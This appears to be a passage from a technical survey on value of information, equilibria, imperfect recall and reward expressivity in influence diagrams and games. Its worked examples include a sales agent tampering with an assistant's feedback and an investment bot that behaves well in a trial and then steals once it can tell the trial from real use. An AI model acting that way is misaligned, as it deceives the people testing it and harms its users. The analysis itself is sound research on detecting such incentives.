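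### When information can hurt

Information can have negative value in games other than the card game. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) points to games that favour whoever moves first, where seeing the first player's move hurts the second player. The paper studies small changes to a game's parameters and proves that, generically, every game can have negative marginal value of information. The only way to rule this out is to restrict in advance which changes to the game are allowed.

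Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty*, show that a player who knows more than a rival about the economic conditions that determine their payoffs can earn less, because the better-informed player may be more uncertain about what the rival will do. This can happen even when the game has only one equilibrium, so it doesn't depend on the players settling on a bad one.

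Extra information can hurt players even when it concerns something they can't influence. *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (2022) gives an example in which two teams compete and everyone does worse when they all perfectly observe a random variable that none of their actions affects.

Extra information can't hurt a player in a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel prove this for a broad class of such games, extending earlier results for finite ones. A player's equilibrium payoff in these games equals the most they can guarantee whatever the opponent does. Extra information can't reduce this guarantee, because the player can ignore it.

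The most player 1 can guarantee herself in the card game is 2, whether or not she sees the card, because player 2 can always hold her to 2 by repeating her guess. Seeing the card still lowers her equilibrium payoff by 1, since that payoff was above 2 only because player 2 had a reason to contradict her.

### More than one equilibrium

All of a single agent's optimal policies have the same expected utility, so the value of information doesn't depend on which one the analyst considers. But different equilibria of a game can have different payoffs. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) gives an example in which one side threatens to retaliate if the other attacks. The side making the threat can commit to it or bluff. The table lists that side's payoff first.

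| | Adversary attacks | Adversary holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrer commits | −1000, −1000 | 1, −1 |
| Deterrer bluffs | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the two sides choose without seeing what the other has chosen, the deterrer commits and the adversary holds back in one equilibrium, while the deterrer bluffs and the adversary attacks in another. In a third, both randomise. The adversary's payoff can therefore be −1, 1 or about 0.

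If the adversary can see whether the deterrer has committed, the deterrer does best to commit and the adversary to hold back. The adversary then gets −1, so seeing the choice may have lowered its payoff by 2, by about 1 or not at all, depending on the equilibrium it would otherwise have been in. In another Nash equilibrium, the adversary would attack even a committed deterrer, so the deterrer bluffs. The adversary then gets 1, but only through a threat that would lose it 1,000 if carried out. Analysts can exclude this equilibrium by requiring subgame perfection, which means that the players' policies must form an equilibrium in every self-contained part of the game. If they keep it, the value of seeing the choice can be anywhere from −2 to 2.

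Equilibria can also differ in what the agents respond to. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* describes a worker who wants a job and is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy. A firm's automated hiring system can see whether the worker went to university but not whether they are lazy. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and going to university lowers the worker's payoff by 1 if they are hard-working and by 2 if they are lazy. The firm gets 3 for hiring a hard worker, −2 for hiring a lazy one, −1 for rejecting a hard worker and 0 for rejecting a lazy one. The firm therefore does best to hire anyone who is at least one third likely to be hard-working.

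| Equilibrium | Hard-working person | Lazy person | Worker's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody attends | Skips university | Skips university | 5 |
| Some attend | Attends half the time | Skips university | 4 |
| Everyone attends | Attends | Attends | 3.5 |

When nobody attends university, the firm hires people without degrees, so a degree would be a waste. When everyone attends, the firm hires graduates and would reject anyone else with a high enough probability that even a lazy worker finds university worthwhile. In the remaining equilibrium, the firm hires every graduate and 80% of the others. This is the only equilibrium in which the worker's choice depends on temperament.

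The effect of an intervention can vary in the same way. Suppose someone sends the worker to university without the firm's knowledge. In an equilibrium where some or all attend, the firm hires the worker and the average payoff is 3.5. In the equilibrium where nobody attends, the firm never expects to meet a graduate, so it might treat one in any way, and the payoff could be anywhere from −1.5 to 3.5. But if the firm knows that everyone has to attend, it learns nothing from a degree and hires the worker, so the payoff is 3.5.

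Observing that a worker went to university gives a different answer from sending one there. The observation rules out the equilibrium in which nobody attends, and it may also be evidence that the worker is hard-working. Given this observation, the worker's expected payoff is 3.5 if everyone attends and 4 if only some do.

### Incentives in some equilibria or in all

An analyst can require an incentive to hold in at least one equilibrium or in all of them. A worker's incentive to respond to temperament exists in one of the three equilibria, so it meets only the weaker requirement.

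An analyst may not know which equilibrium the agents will reach. To show that they won't develop a harmful incentive, the analyst should therefore check that it holds in no equilibrium. To rely on a useful incentive, such as a system's incentive to respond to a warning, the analyst should check that it holds in every equilibrium. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* also allows for reporting the lowest and highest answers across equilibria, or for assigning probabilities to the possible policies. Assigning probabilities gives a single answer, but the analyst has to justify them.

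Even when all the equilibria agree, the phrase "every optimal policy" is ambiguous. Consider the card game when both players know that player 1 can see the card. In every equilibrium, player 2 repeats player 1's guess. He does this only if each of her guesses is wrong at most a third of the time, so her guess must depend on the card. But since he repeats whatever she says, she would also get 2 by saying "red" every time, so one of her best responses to his policy ignores the card.

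She has a response incentive if the term means that her policy responds to the card in every equilibrium, but not if it means that every best response to player 2's policy responds to the card. The two definitions are equivalent for a single agent, because any best response is then an optimal policy for the whole problem.

Randomisation creates another difficulty. A response incentive is defined in terms of what the agent would have decided if X had been different and all the random terms had stayed the same. If the agent randomises, the analyst must specify how its random choice would carry over to the case where X is different, because many mechanisms can produce the same decision probabilities. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* assumes that an agent makes an independent random draw for each rule it might follow and each observation it might receive.

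Suppose two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. In equilibrium, each shows heads half the time. One player also sees a weather report unrelated to the game. Even if that player flips a fair coin whatever the weather, separate flips for rain and sunshine may land differently. The player might then have shown the other side in different weather, which meets the formal condition for a response. With separate flips, this condition holds in every equilibrium, even though the report is useless. If the player used the same flip in all weather, the condition would fail in the equilibrium where the player ignores the report. A single agent with sufficient recall always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise, so its response incentives don't depend on whether flips are separate or shared.

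### Signalling and manipulation

In a game, an agent can affect its utility by influencing what another agent decides. In the hiring example, a university degree doesn't make a worker more useful to the firm, but it can get the worker hired because the firm treats it as evidence of temperament. In 2007, Avi Pfeffer and Ya'akov Gal called such reasons for acting "reasoning patterns", which include signalling and manipulation. Causal games can represent the models they used, so an analyst can study these patterns alongside questions about interventions.

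Francis Rhys Ward, Francesca Toni and Francesco Belardinelli studied incentives to manipulate feedback in 2022. To see how such an incentive can arise, suppose a shopping assistant uses a customer's feedback to learn which of two brands, A or B, she prefers. She is equally likely to prefer either. The assistant gets a payoff of 1 if it orders the brand she prefers, and brand A's sales agent gets a payoff of 1 if the assistant orders A. Before learning her preference, the sales agent can give up 0.2 of its payoff to make the feedback favour A whichever brand she prefers. The assistant can't tell whether the sales agent has done this.

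If nobody could tamper with the feedback, the assistant would always order the right brand and the sales agent would get 0.5 on average. If the sales agent starts tampering while the assistant still trusts the feedback, the assistant orders A every time. The sales agent then gets 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

The sales agent still has an incentive to tamper when the assistant knows that it can. As long as there is some chance that the feedback is honest, feedback in favour of A is evidence that the customer prefers A. The assistant does best to follow it, so the sales agent does best to tamper. In every equilibrium, the sales agent always tampers and the assistant orders the right brand only half the time.

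The sales agent doesn't necessarily benefit from being able to tamper. When it always tampers, feedback in favour of A carries no information, so the assistant loses nothing by sometimes ordering B. In equilibrium, the assistant can order A any fraction of the time from 40% up, provided that it still orders B when the feedback favours B. The sales agent's payoff is therefore between 0.2 and 0.8, compared with 0.5 if it couldn't tamper. Thus the value of control, like the value of information, can be negative when other agents know about it. The sales agent still has an incentive to control the feedback in every equilibrium, because tampering is its best response once the assistant has chosen its rule.

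A designer who tested the assistant against today's sales agents might miss this problem if none of them had learned to tamper yet. The diagram would show beforehand that the problem is possible, because a directed path runs from the sales agent's decision through the feedback and the assistant's order to the sales agent's payoff. As in a single-agent diagram, the incentive could not exist without such a path.

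### What the players believe about one another

The basic theory of causal games assumes that every agent knows the game's distributions. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* describes this as a common prior assumption and leaves relaxing it to other work. The assumption fails when player 1 secretly sees the card, because player 2 is then wrong about which game they are playing.

Vonk and colleagues distinguish imperfect information (uncertainty about what has happened in a game) from incomplete information (uncertainty about the game's structure). Bayesian games represent incomplete information by giving each player a type. Each player knows their own type and derives beliefs about the other players' types from a common prior.

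In the card game, suppose player 1 has two possible types, one that can see the card and one that can't. Player 2 doesn't know which type she is, but both players know that she can see with probability λ. If she tells the truth when she can see and otherwise picks a colour at random, her guess is wrong with probability (1 − λ)/2. Player 2 then expects a payoff of 6 × (1 − λ)/2 for contradicting her and 2 for repeating her guess, so he contradicts her if λ is below 1/3 and repeats her guess if it is above.

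If the probability player 2 assigns to player 1 seeing the card is below that threshold, player 1 gets 6 if she can see it and 3 if she can't, so she gains 3 from seeing it. Above the threshold, she gets 2 either way. Player 1 can therefore gain from seeing the card even if player 2 has some suspicion that she can.

Other equilibria are possible when λ is small. For example, if player 1 says "red" whenever she can't see the card, player 2's best response can be to contradict "red" and repeat "black". Player 1 then gets 4 on average if she can see the card and 3 if she can't, so seeing it is worth only 1 to her. Adding the players' beliefs to the model makes it possible to analyse secrecy, but it doesn't remove the problem of choosing between equilibria.

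A common prior also excludes some forms of deception. Player 2 may be unsure whether player 1 can see, but he can't be certain that she is unable to see when in fact she can. An analyst can model an agent that is certain of something false by treating the deception as a post-policy intervention or by letting the agents' priors differ.

### Whether agents reach an equilibrium

An equilibrium requires each agent to respond well to the policies the others follow. People often fail to do this, and programs that learned in different environments may not predict one another correctly. Vonk and colleagues acknowledge that doubts about rationality have led to scepticism about game-theoretic models, but don't try to settle the matter.

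Without any assumption about player 2, however, an analyst can say little about how much player 1 gains by seeing the card. She gets between 2 and 6 if she sees it and tells the truth, and between 2 and 3 if she can't see it and guesses at random. Her gain could therefore be anything from −1 to 4, depending on how player 2 behaves in each case.

An assumption weaker than equilibrium often suffices. Mechanised graphs work with any specification of how agents choose their rules, including one in which they accept policies slightly worse than the best. Suppose player 1 responds optimally but player 2 may lose up to ε compared with his best response. When she can't see the card, he may repeat her guess with probability up to ε, so she gets at least 3 − ε. When he knows that she can see it, he loses 2 by contradicting a truthful guess, so he may do so with probability up to ε/2, and she gets at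 most 2 + 2ε. Seeing the card therefore still leaves her worse off as long as ε is below 1/3.

Small mistakes matter more when an equilibrium depends on players being indifferent. The sales agent's lowest payoff, for example, requires the assistant to order A exactly 40% of the time, and the sales agent would be equally willing to stop tampering. An analyst who allows for mistakes has to consider a larger set of policies, which makes it harder to show that an incentive always holds and easier to show that it might.

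An analyst who knows the other agents' actual policies can treat those agents as chance nodes and use the single-agent definitions, without assuming an equilibrium. This works for a trained program whose policy no longer changes. But Kenton and colleagues point out that the process that creates a system can adapt even if the finished system can't. A thermostat, for instance, won't adjust if someone changes the heater so that it cools the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. Similarly, a trained program may behave as a fixed part of the environment today but respond to a change after its developers retrain it.

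## What happens when the agent forgets

Enlarging the state works only if the agent can remember the enlarged state, whether that is a history or a belief state. Diagrams and games don't require such memory, because the analyst chooses which arrows lead into each decision. Memory is therefore the first point on which the repairs give different answers.

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) gives several reasons why a designed agent might lack information it once had, even though computers have plenty of memory. A driving assistant that takes over after a human error needs to judge how good the driver is, but privacy rules may forbid it from storing information about that person. Copies of one program may run on many machines that can't contact each other. A developer may also test an agent in simulation, and the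 copy that later acts in the real world won't know what the simulated copy did. In both cases, an analyst can treat the copies as one agent that forgets.

### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduces the standard example. A driver wants to leave a motorway at the second of two exits. Taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second is worth 4, and missing both is worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

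He therefore has to follow the same rule at both. If he continues with probability p each time, he takes the second exit with probability p(1 − p) and misses both with probability p². His expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Always continuing pays 1 and always exiting pays 0, so the best fixed choice yields 1. A driver who remembers gets 4.

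If an analyst uses histories as states, the two exits become different states, and the optimal policy is to continue at the first and leave at the second. That policy earns 4, but this driver can't follow it. To model him, the analyst must require the policy to treat both states alike. With that restriction, no deterministic policy based on the current state is optimal.

Ranking outcomes directly requires a similar correction. A driver with a memory can guarantee any of the three outcomes, so swapping their utilities only changes which one he picks. The absent-minded driver can guarantee taking the first exit or missing both, but his chance of taking the second exit is at most 1/4. His options therefore lack the symmetry that the permutation argument assumes.

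### Whether the driver should keep to his plan

Piccione and Rubinstein also asked whether the driver would still want to follow his plan once he reached an exit. Suppose he considers only plans that don't randomize, and he plans to continue. At an exit, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving has an expected payoff of 2, while continuing has a payoff of 1. They point out that he now wants to change his plan, although neither his information nor his preferences have changed. But if he concludes that he would also have left at the first exit, he must be at the first exit now, so he should continue.

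Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that the considerations at the two stages differ but are not inconsistent. In their approach, the driver controls only his current action and takes his action at the other exit as given. Suppose his plan is to continue with probability 2/3. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two thirds of the time, so when he finds himself at an exit, it is the first with probability 3/5. Leaving now has an expected payoff of 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing has an expected payoff of 2 at the first exit and 1 at the second, which also averages 1.6, so he has no reason to abandon the plan.

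The inconsistency returns if the driver keeps the probability of 3/5 but assumes that any new rule will apply at both exits, because he would then prefer to continue with probability 1/3. Tewolde and colleagues avoid this by matching each way of assigning probabilities with a suitable decision theory. A driver who assumes that both choices change together should reason that every trip reaches an exit, so he learns nothing about how the trip will go from being at one. He therefore still maximises 4p − 3p². Definitions of incentives that compare whole policies from the outset don't depend on this dispute, because p = 2/3 is a rational choice under both approaches.

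### Proofs that assume a deterministic policy

Many arguments about incentives begin by choosing an optimal policy that never randomises. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott et al., 2023) shows when this is justified. If an agent never faces the same decision twice without knowing it, its expected payoff is linear in the probability of each action at each decision. Moving all the probability to the best action therefore never lowers the payoff, and doing this at every decision produces a deterministic policy that does at least as well. The argument fails for the driver because his expected payoff contains a p² term. Whenever an agent is absent-minded across two decisions that can affect its payoff, there are payoffs for which some randomised policy beats every deterministic one.

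An analyst who considers only fixed choices gets the driver's incentives wrong. Knowing which exit he has reached raises the driver's payoff from 4/3 to 4, so the information is worth 8/3, but the analyst would value it at 3. The analyst can also assign value to useless information. Suppose a lamp at each exit shows red two thirds of the time, independently of everything else. A driver who can't randomise could continue on red and leave otherwise, which raises his payoff from 1 to 4/3. The lamp is worth 1/3 to him, although it is worthless by the d-separation test because it can affect his payoff only through his own decision. A driver who can randomise gains nothing from the lamp.

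Forgetting also affects response incentives. Every optimal policy for the absent-minded driver randomises, so if he makes separate random draws for rain and sunshine, he counts as responding to the weather, just like the player with the useless weather report.

Tewolde and colleagues describe a more practical case. A content recommendation system runs on many people's phones and has no contact with its designers for a day. The designers want to use that day to learn what users like. If every copy follows the same deterministic rule, all users see the same content and the designers learn very little. They learn more if each copy randomises its choices.

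### Forgetfulness and absent-mindedness

The driver doesn't know whether he has already made a decision. Fox and colleagues use "forgetfulness" for a different case, in which an agent knows which decision it faces but has forgotten something it saw or did earlier. An ordinary influence diagram looks the same in both cases, with two decisions and no arrow from the earlier one to the later one. The difference appears in the mechanised graph, which also has a node for each decision rule.

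A forgetful agent has a separate rule for each decision, while an absent-minded agent has one rule with arrows to two or more decisions. Each arrow stands for an independent draw from the same probabilities. Two decisions can share a rule only if they offer the same actions and the same possible observations. Under perfect recall, decisions can't share a rule, because the agent always knows more at the later decision than at the earlier one.

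The test for sufficient recall doesn't detect absent-mindedness. It checks for cycles among an agent's decision rules, and the driver has only one rule, so there is no cycle. Fox and colleagues note that the definition implicitly assumes each rule governs a single decision. An analyst has to check that assumption separately before relying on results for soluble diagrams.

Absent-mindedness in this formal sense is common because researchers often train agents to follow a stationary policy, which applies the same rule to the current state at every time step. This does no harm in a fully observed Markov decision process. But in a Markov game, where several agents affect the state, there may be no equilibrium in stationary policies if play continues forever. Fox and colleagues attribute this to absent-mindedness, since an equilibrium is guaranteed if the agents may use a different rule at each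 step.

### A game with no equilibrium

Ordinary forgetfulness can also leave a game without an equilibrium. In an example from Fox and colleagues, Alice and Bob play matching pennies, in which Alice wins 1 from Bob if their coins match and he wins 1 from her if they don't. Bob must submit his move in advance and confirm it on the day of the game. If his two moves differ, he forfeits and loses 1. On the day, he can't remember which move he submitted.

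Suppose first that Bob randomises separately each time. If Alice shows one side more often, he does best to choose the opposite side both times, and she would then switch. If she shows each side half the time, Bob breaks even when his moves agree and loses when they don't. His only best responses are therefore "heads both times" and "tails both times", but Alice can beat either by always showing the side he chooses, so no pair of policies is stable. If Bob tried to be unpredictable by flipping a fair coin each time, his moves would disagree half the time and he would lose 0.5 on average.

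The usual existence proof fails because it requires any blend of two best responses to also be a best response. "Heads both times" and "tails both times" are equally good against a fair coin, but blending them separately at each decision can produce one heads and one tails, a forfeit that neither strategy would cause on its own.

Bob can solve the problem with a mixed policy, randomising once at the start. He flips a coin and then plays either heads both times or tails both times. His moves always agree and Alice can't predict them, so both break even on average and neither can gain by changing policy. Fox and colleagues show this in the graph by adding a node for the initial coin flip, with arrows to both of Bob's decisions. Every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed policies.

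However, Bob now has to know on the day how the coin landed. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) describes the same problem using a footballer who takes a penalty, and rejects mixed policies because they give the agent a form of memory it is supposed to lack. Mixed policies don't help the absent-minded driver either. If he chooses a fixed rule at random before setting out, he takes the first exit or misses both, so his expected payoff can't exceed 1. Randomising at the start helps a forgetful agent coordinate with itself, but the driver needs his two choices to differ.

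In a correlated equilibrium, a trusted mediator draws a policy for each player and recommends it to them, and no player gains by departing from the recommendation. A correlated equilibrium always exists, because every equilibrium in mixed policies is one. Fox and colleagues define a second version in which the mediator makes each recommendation only when the player reaches the decision it applies to. In Bob's case, the mediator would say "heads" in advance and again on the day, so Bob would not have to remember it.

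The timing of the mediator's recommendations can change the players' payoffs. Suppose a job applicant is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy and can send one of two free signals. The employer gets 10 for hiring a hard worker, 0 for hiring a lazy one and 6 for hiring nobody. A job is worth 4 to a hard worker and 6 to a lazy one. In every ordinary correlated equilibrium, the employer hires nobody. If the mediator waits until the applicant's temperament is settled, it can tell only hard workers which signal will get them hired. Lazy applicants guess correctly half the time, so two thirds of those who send the right signal are hard-working, and hiring them earns the employer 20/3 on average. The applicant's average payoff rises from 0 to 3.5, and the employer's from 6 to 6.5. Adding a mediator therefore restores an equilibrium but also changes the incentives under study.

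If the analyst allows neither mixed policies nor a mediator, a game may have no equilibrium. Every incentive then holds "in all equilibria" and none holds "in some equilibrium", so a designer who found that a harmful incentive appears in no equilibrium would have no reason to be reassured. *Imperfect-Recall Games* proves that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can check whether an equilibrium exists, even in two-player zero-sum games where only one player forgets.

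### What memory is worth

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde et al., 2024) defines the value of recall as a player's payoff with perfect recall divided by its payoff without it. Perfect recall restores only the player's own past observations and actions. The driver's payoff is 4 with perfect recall and 4/3 without it, so the driver's value of recall is 3.

Memory can raise a single agent's best attainable payoff only if the agent is absent-minded or the problem contains chance events. Otherwise the agent can choose a deterministic plan in advance and infer its past actions from that plan.

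When the loss comes from absent-mindedness alone, Berker and colleagues bound it using how often an agent could reach the best outcome by randomising. To take the second exit, the driver must continue at the first and leave at the second. If he does each with probability 1/2, he succeeds a quarter of the time, so his value of recall can't exceed 4. The actual value is lower because he also earns something if he misses both exits. The bound can grow quickly. If an agent must choose left five times and then right five times, and its memory resets after each choice, its best strategy is to flip a fair coin each time. This succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts, whereas an agent that remembers always succeeds.

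An agent incurs a loss when it forgets how chance events turned out. Suppose an agent sees one of n equally likely cards and must name it twice, the second time after forgetting it. It succeeds with probability 1/n, so its value of recall is n. If a problem has both sources of loss, multiplying the two bounds gives a bound on the total.

When other players are involved, a better memory can hurt everyone. Berker and colleagues describe a customer, also called Alice, who can try out an investment bot before trusting it with her money. In an example with made-up payoffs, Alice gets 1 and the bot gets nothing if she walks away or if the bot cheats during the trial. If the bot behaves well both in the trial and with her money, each gets 3. If it behaves well in the trial and then takes her money, it gets 5 and she gets nothing.

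A bot that can't tell the trial from the real thing must use the same rule in both. If it behaves well with probability c, its expected payoff is 3c² + 5c(1 − c) = 5c − 2c², which is highest at c = 1, so it always behaves well and Alice can trust it. A bot with a memory would behave well in the trial and then take her money, so Alice walks away if she knows it has one. The bot's payoff then falls from 3 to 0 and hers from 3 to 1. If the bot had acquired its memory in secret, it would have gained 2. As in the card game, whether the incentive is positive or negative depends on whether the other player knows.

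### The largest gain over all payoffs

The value of recall depends on the payoffs, which designers may not know when they decide what an agent can remember. Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *What You Earn from What You Learn*, remove them from the calculation. They define the value of extra information as the largest ratio that any non-negative payoffs could produce:

largest value, over all payoffs v, of V_informed(v) / V_uninformed(v)

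Here V is the best attainable expected payoff. They assume that no agent is absent-minded.

This ratio is the answer to a graph-colouring problem. The graph has a point for each outcome that a given deterministic policy of the informed agent can reach. A line joins two points if their outcomes require different actions in situations that the uninformed agent can't tell apart. The uninformed agent can therefore aim for a group of outcomes with a single policy only if no line joins any two of them. The informed agent collects the payoffs at all the points, while the uninformed agent collects those in one such group.

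In ordinary colouring, joined points must have different colours, and the aim is to use as few colours as possible. Fractional colouring also allows mixtures, such as a point that is half red and half blue. The smallest total amount of colour needed is the graph's fractional chromatic number. The largest ratio equals the highest value of this number across all policies the informed agent could follow.

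A buyer who can't tell whether a used car is good or a lemon wants to buy it if it's good and decline it if it's a lemon. These two outcomes require different actions in situations that look the same to her, so they are joined in the graph and need two colours. An inspection can therefore at most double her expected payoff. This limit doesn't depend on the odds, because the payoffs can offset them. Even if 99% of cars are good, an inspection doubles her expected payoff when declining a lemon is worth 99 times as much as buying a good car.

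The ratio limits how much information can be worth, but doesn't estimate its worth. The pump operator who has no gauge and decides once, in the morning, faces the same graph as the car buyer. Knowing the pump's condition raises the operator's expected output from 6 to 8, a ratio of 1.33 against a maximum of 2. If the maximum is close to 1, the information would add little whatever the agent's objective. If it is large, the information could matter a lot for some objective, perhaps one that nobody would choose. Ratios also depend on where zero is, unlike the differences used in the earlier definitions. Adding 100 to every payoff leaves the operator's gain at 2 but lowers the ratio to about 1.02.

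For an agent with perfect recall, the largest gain from seeing everything is always a whole number, but the gain from remembering need not be. For example, an agent might face one of five equally likely cases arranged in a ring. It learns which case it is in, forgets, and must then answer two questions, one shared with each neighbouring case. Neighbouring cases require opposite answers to the question they share. An agent that has forgotten its case must answer a shared question the same way in both cases, so it can't succeed in two neighbouring cases. It can therefore succeed in at most two of the five cases, or 2/5 of the time. An agent that remembers always succeeds, so remembering improves the success rate by a factor of 5/2.

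The two calculations also differ in difficulty. Deciding whether perfect information could be worth at least a given ratio is NP-complete. Such problems can be hard to solve, but a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, which here is a policy for the informed agent. For recall, even checking a proposed policy is hard, because the conflicts can form any graph and computing the fractional chromatic number of an arbitrary graph is hard. The problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that computer scientists believe is strictly harder than NP, and even a rough approximation is NP-hard. For perfect information, the 2026 paper gives an efficient algorithm when each observation leaves only a few situations open.

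These results limit what an analyst can learn from structure alone. The d-separation test is fast because it checks only whether an observation could have some value in some model with the same diagram. How large that value could be is much harder to compute, even with no payoffs to consider and every possible course of events written out as a tree. Absent-minded agents are a partial exception, because the 2024 paper gives a simple formula for the largest value of recall over all payoffs when there are no chance events. For the driver's road, this maximum is 4, which he would reach if the second exit were the only outcome with a positive payoff.

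### Randomising instead of remembering

Sometimes an agent can make up for a poor memory by acting at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives an example much like the earlier one with two blue states. A deterministic agent without memory never reaches its target there, but one that chooses at random eventually does.

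Cifuentes uses the example to extend an earlier theorem about what capable agents must know. The theorem states that if an agent is capable enough, anyone who can set it enough goals can estimate its environment's transition probabilities from its choices. The original proof assumed that the agent sees the full state and never randomises.

The method lets the agent succeed either by starting with one action and having a certain transition occur at most k times in the next n attempts, or by starting with another action and having the transition occur more than k times. The first option becomes easier as k increases, so the value of k at which the agent switches to it shows roughly how often the agent expects the transition. If the agent randomises, the analyst uses the opening action it takes more often. This works if the agent always achieves more than half the best possible chance of success,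 and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

The extension to partial observation relies on random movement. If every state can be reached from every other, an agent that moves at random will eventually make all n attempts, even if it can't see where it is. Its best chance of success is therefore the same as with full observation, and its first action reveals just as much. So an agent can have an incentive to know the odds of a transition that it can never observe.

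That incentive comes from defining the goals in terms of hidden states, so the agent can achieve a goal without ever knowing it has. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to observations and every state looked alike, an optimal agent would need to know nothing about the world.

The goals also have no deadline. The best policy chooses its first action deliberately and then moves at random, so the agent must know which step is its first. But an agent that couldn't tell could do almost as well by taking the preferred action 99% of the time at every step, because wandering for longer carries no penalty. Cifuentes acknowledges that the theorem might fail if time mattered. The driver, by contrast, passes each exit only once, and randomising earns him a third of what he would get by remembering.

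## When the objective depends on history or can be changed

The standard definitions assume a fixed reward for each state and action, and this assumption can fail even when the agent has a perfect memory. There may be no such reward that expresses what the designer wants. The agent's actions may change the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. Or its behaviour in one episode (a stretch of activity that training scores separately) may affect later episodes, effects that the reward doesn't include. Enlarging the state often makes it possible to express a task as a reward, but it doesn't settle whose preferences count, and the analyst must also extend the objective to find incentives that cross episodes.

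### Tasks that no reward expresses

Suppose a delivery robot alternates between North Street and South Street. It can keep left or right on each, and its designer accepts either side as long as the robot uses the same one on both streets. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that no reward based only on the current state and action can express a task like this. The paper's example accepts exactly the policies that take different actions in two states, and renaming the actions in one state turns it into the robot's task.

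Let N(left) be the total discounted reward for always keeping left on North Street, and define N(right), S(left) and S(right) in the same way. A policy's value is then one N term plus one S term, so

V(left, left) + V(right, right) = V(left, right) + V(right, left)

because both sides add up the same four terms. The designer needs each policy on the left of the equation to be worth more than each policy on the right, which is impossible when the sums are equal. For example, a reward of 1 for keeping left on either street ranks "right on both" last, although it is acceptable.

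The task remains inexpressible even if the robot's choice of side affects which street it visits next. If an acceptable policy isn't optimal, the agent can reach an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time without ever lowering the policy's value, so every policy along the way must also be acceptable. But the robot can't get from "left on both" to "right on both" this way without passing through a policy that mixes sides. If both acceptable policies are optimal, either side is optimal on each street, so the mixed policies are optimal too.

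Abel and colleagues find similar examples among tasks that rank policies or fixed-length sequences of states and actions. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They applied it to random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

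Some of these failures are easy to repair. In another of their examples, the designer accepts one policy and rejects another that differs only in a state the agent never reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports that constructing the states in a simple way resolves this case. For the robot, the designer can add the side it used on the previous street to the state and reward it for using the same side again. In the extreme case, the state must contain the whole history. Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards defined on such states are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length.

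Enlarging the state also changes what the agent has an incentive to know. Suppose the robot makes one trip along both streets and gets a reward of 1 if it uses the same side on each. Like the agent that had to match two choices of heads or tails, it doesn't need a memory if it always drives where it intends to. But if it skids to the other side of the first street 10% of the time, its average reward is 0.9 without a memory and 1 with one. Remembering its past position is then worth 0.1, even if that position has no effect on where it can drive next.

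### Several goals, risk and lost options

A designer can make any one deterministic policy optimal by rewarding the agent for following it. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) therefore set a stricter test, in which the reward must rank all policies correctly. They argue that training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to compare the imperfect ones.

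Combining several goals into a single reward provably requires giving each a fixed weight and adding them up. Suppose a robot makes four deliveries a day across two districts, and its designer scores each policy by the lower of the two districts' expected deliveries. No single reward can express this objective, because the lower of two numbers is not a fixed weighted sum of them.

| Policy | Expected deliveries, north | Expected deliveries, south | Smaller number |
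|---|---|---|---|
| All to the north | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All to the south | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Two to each | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Whatever weights the designer chooses, the weighted total for the last policy is the average of the other two, so it can't be higher than both. Skalse and Abate show that the same limit rules out strict priorities among goals, counting how many targets a policy meets, and maximising one goal subject to a minimum for another, except where the extra goals make no difference.

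Enlarging the state doesn't help with the robot's task as stated. If the robot tosses a coin each morning and serves only one district that day, the expected number of deliveries to each district is still two, so the designer considers this policy as good as splitting the deliveries. But under any utility over complete histories, the coin toss's expected utility is the average of the utilities of an all-north day and an all-south day, so it can't be higher than both. Causal influence diagrams have the same limitation because their agents maximise expected utility. If the designer instead scores each day by the number of deliveries that actually reached the district with fewer, the objective is a utility over histories, and adding the deliveries so far to the state is enough.

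Adding a running total to the state also lets a reward represent most attitudes to risk. A cautious designer may prefer a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists often represent such caution with a utility function in which each extra unit of reward counts for less than the one before. An additive reward can do this only if the state includes the total so far, because otherwise the value of the next unit can't depend on how many the agent already has.

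Skalse and Abate also introduce modal tasks, which depend on what the agent could have done. One example is the instruction to always be able to return to the starting point. A record of a robot crossing a bridge doesn't show whether the bridge would have held for the journey back. A designer who knew the environment perfectly could work out which states allow a return and reward those, but would have to change the reward whenever the environment changed.

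### When preferences change

The tasks so far are hard to express, but they stay the same whatever the agent does. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that can change what their users want. Its dynamic-reward MDP adds a variable θ to the usual model to represent everything about a person that affects how they judge events, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the system's action can affect both the next state and the next θ.

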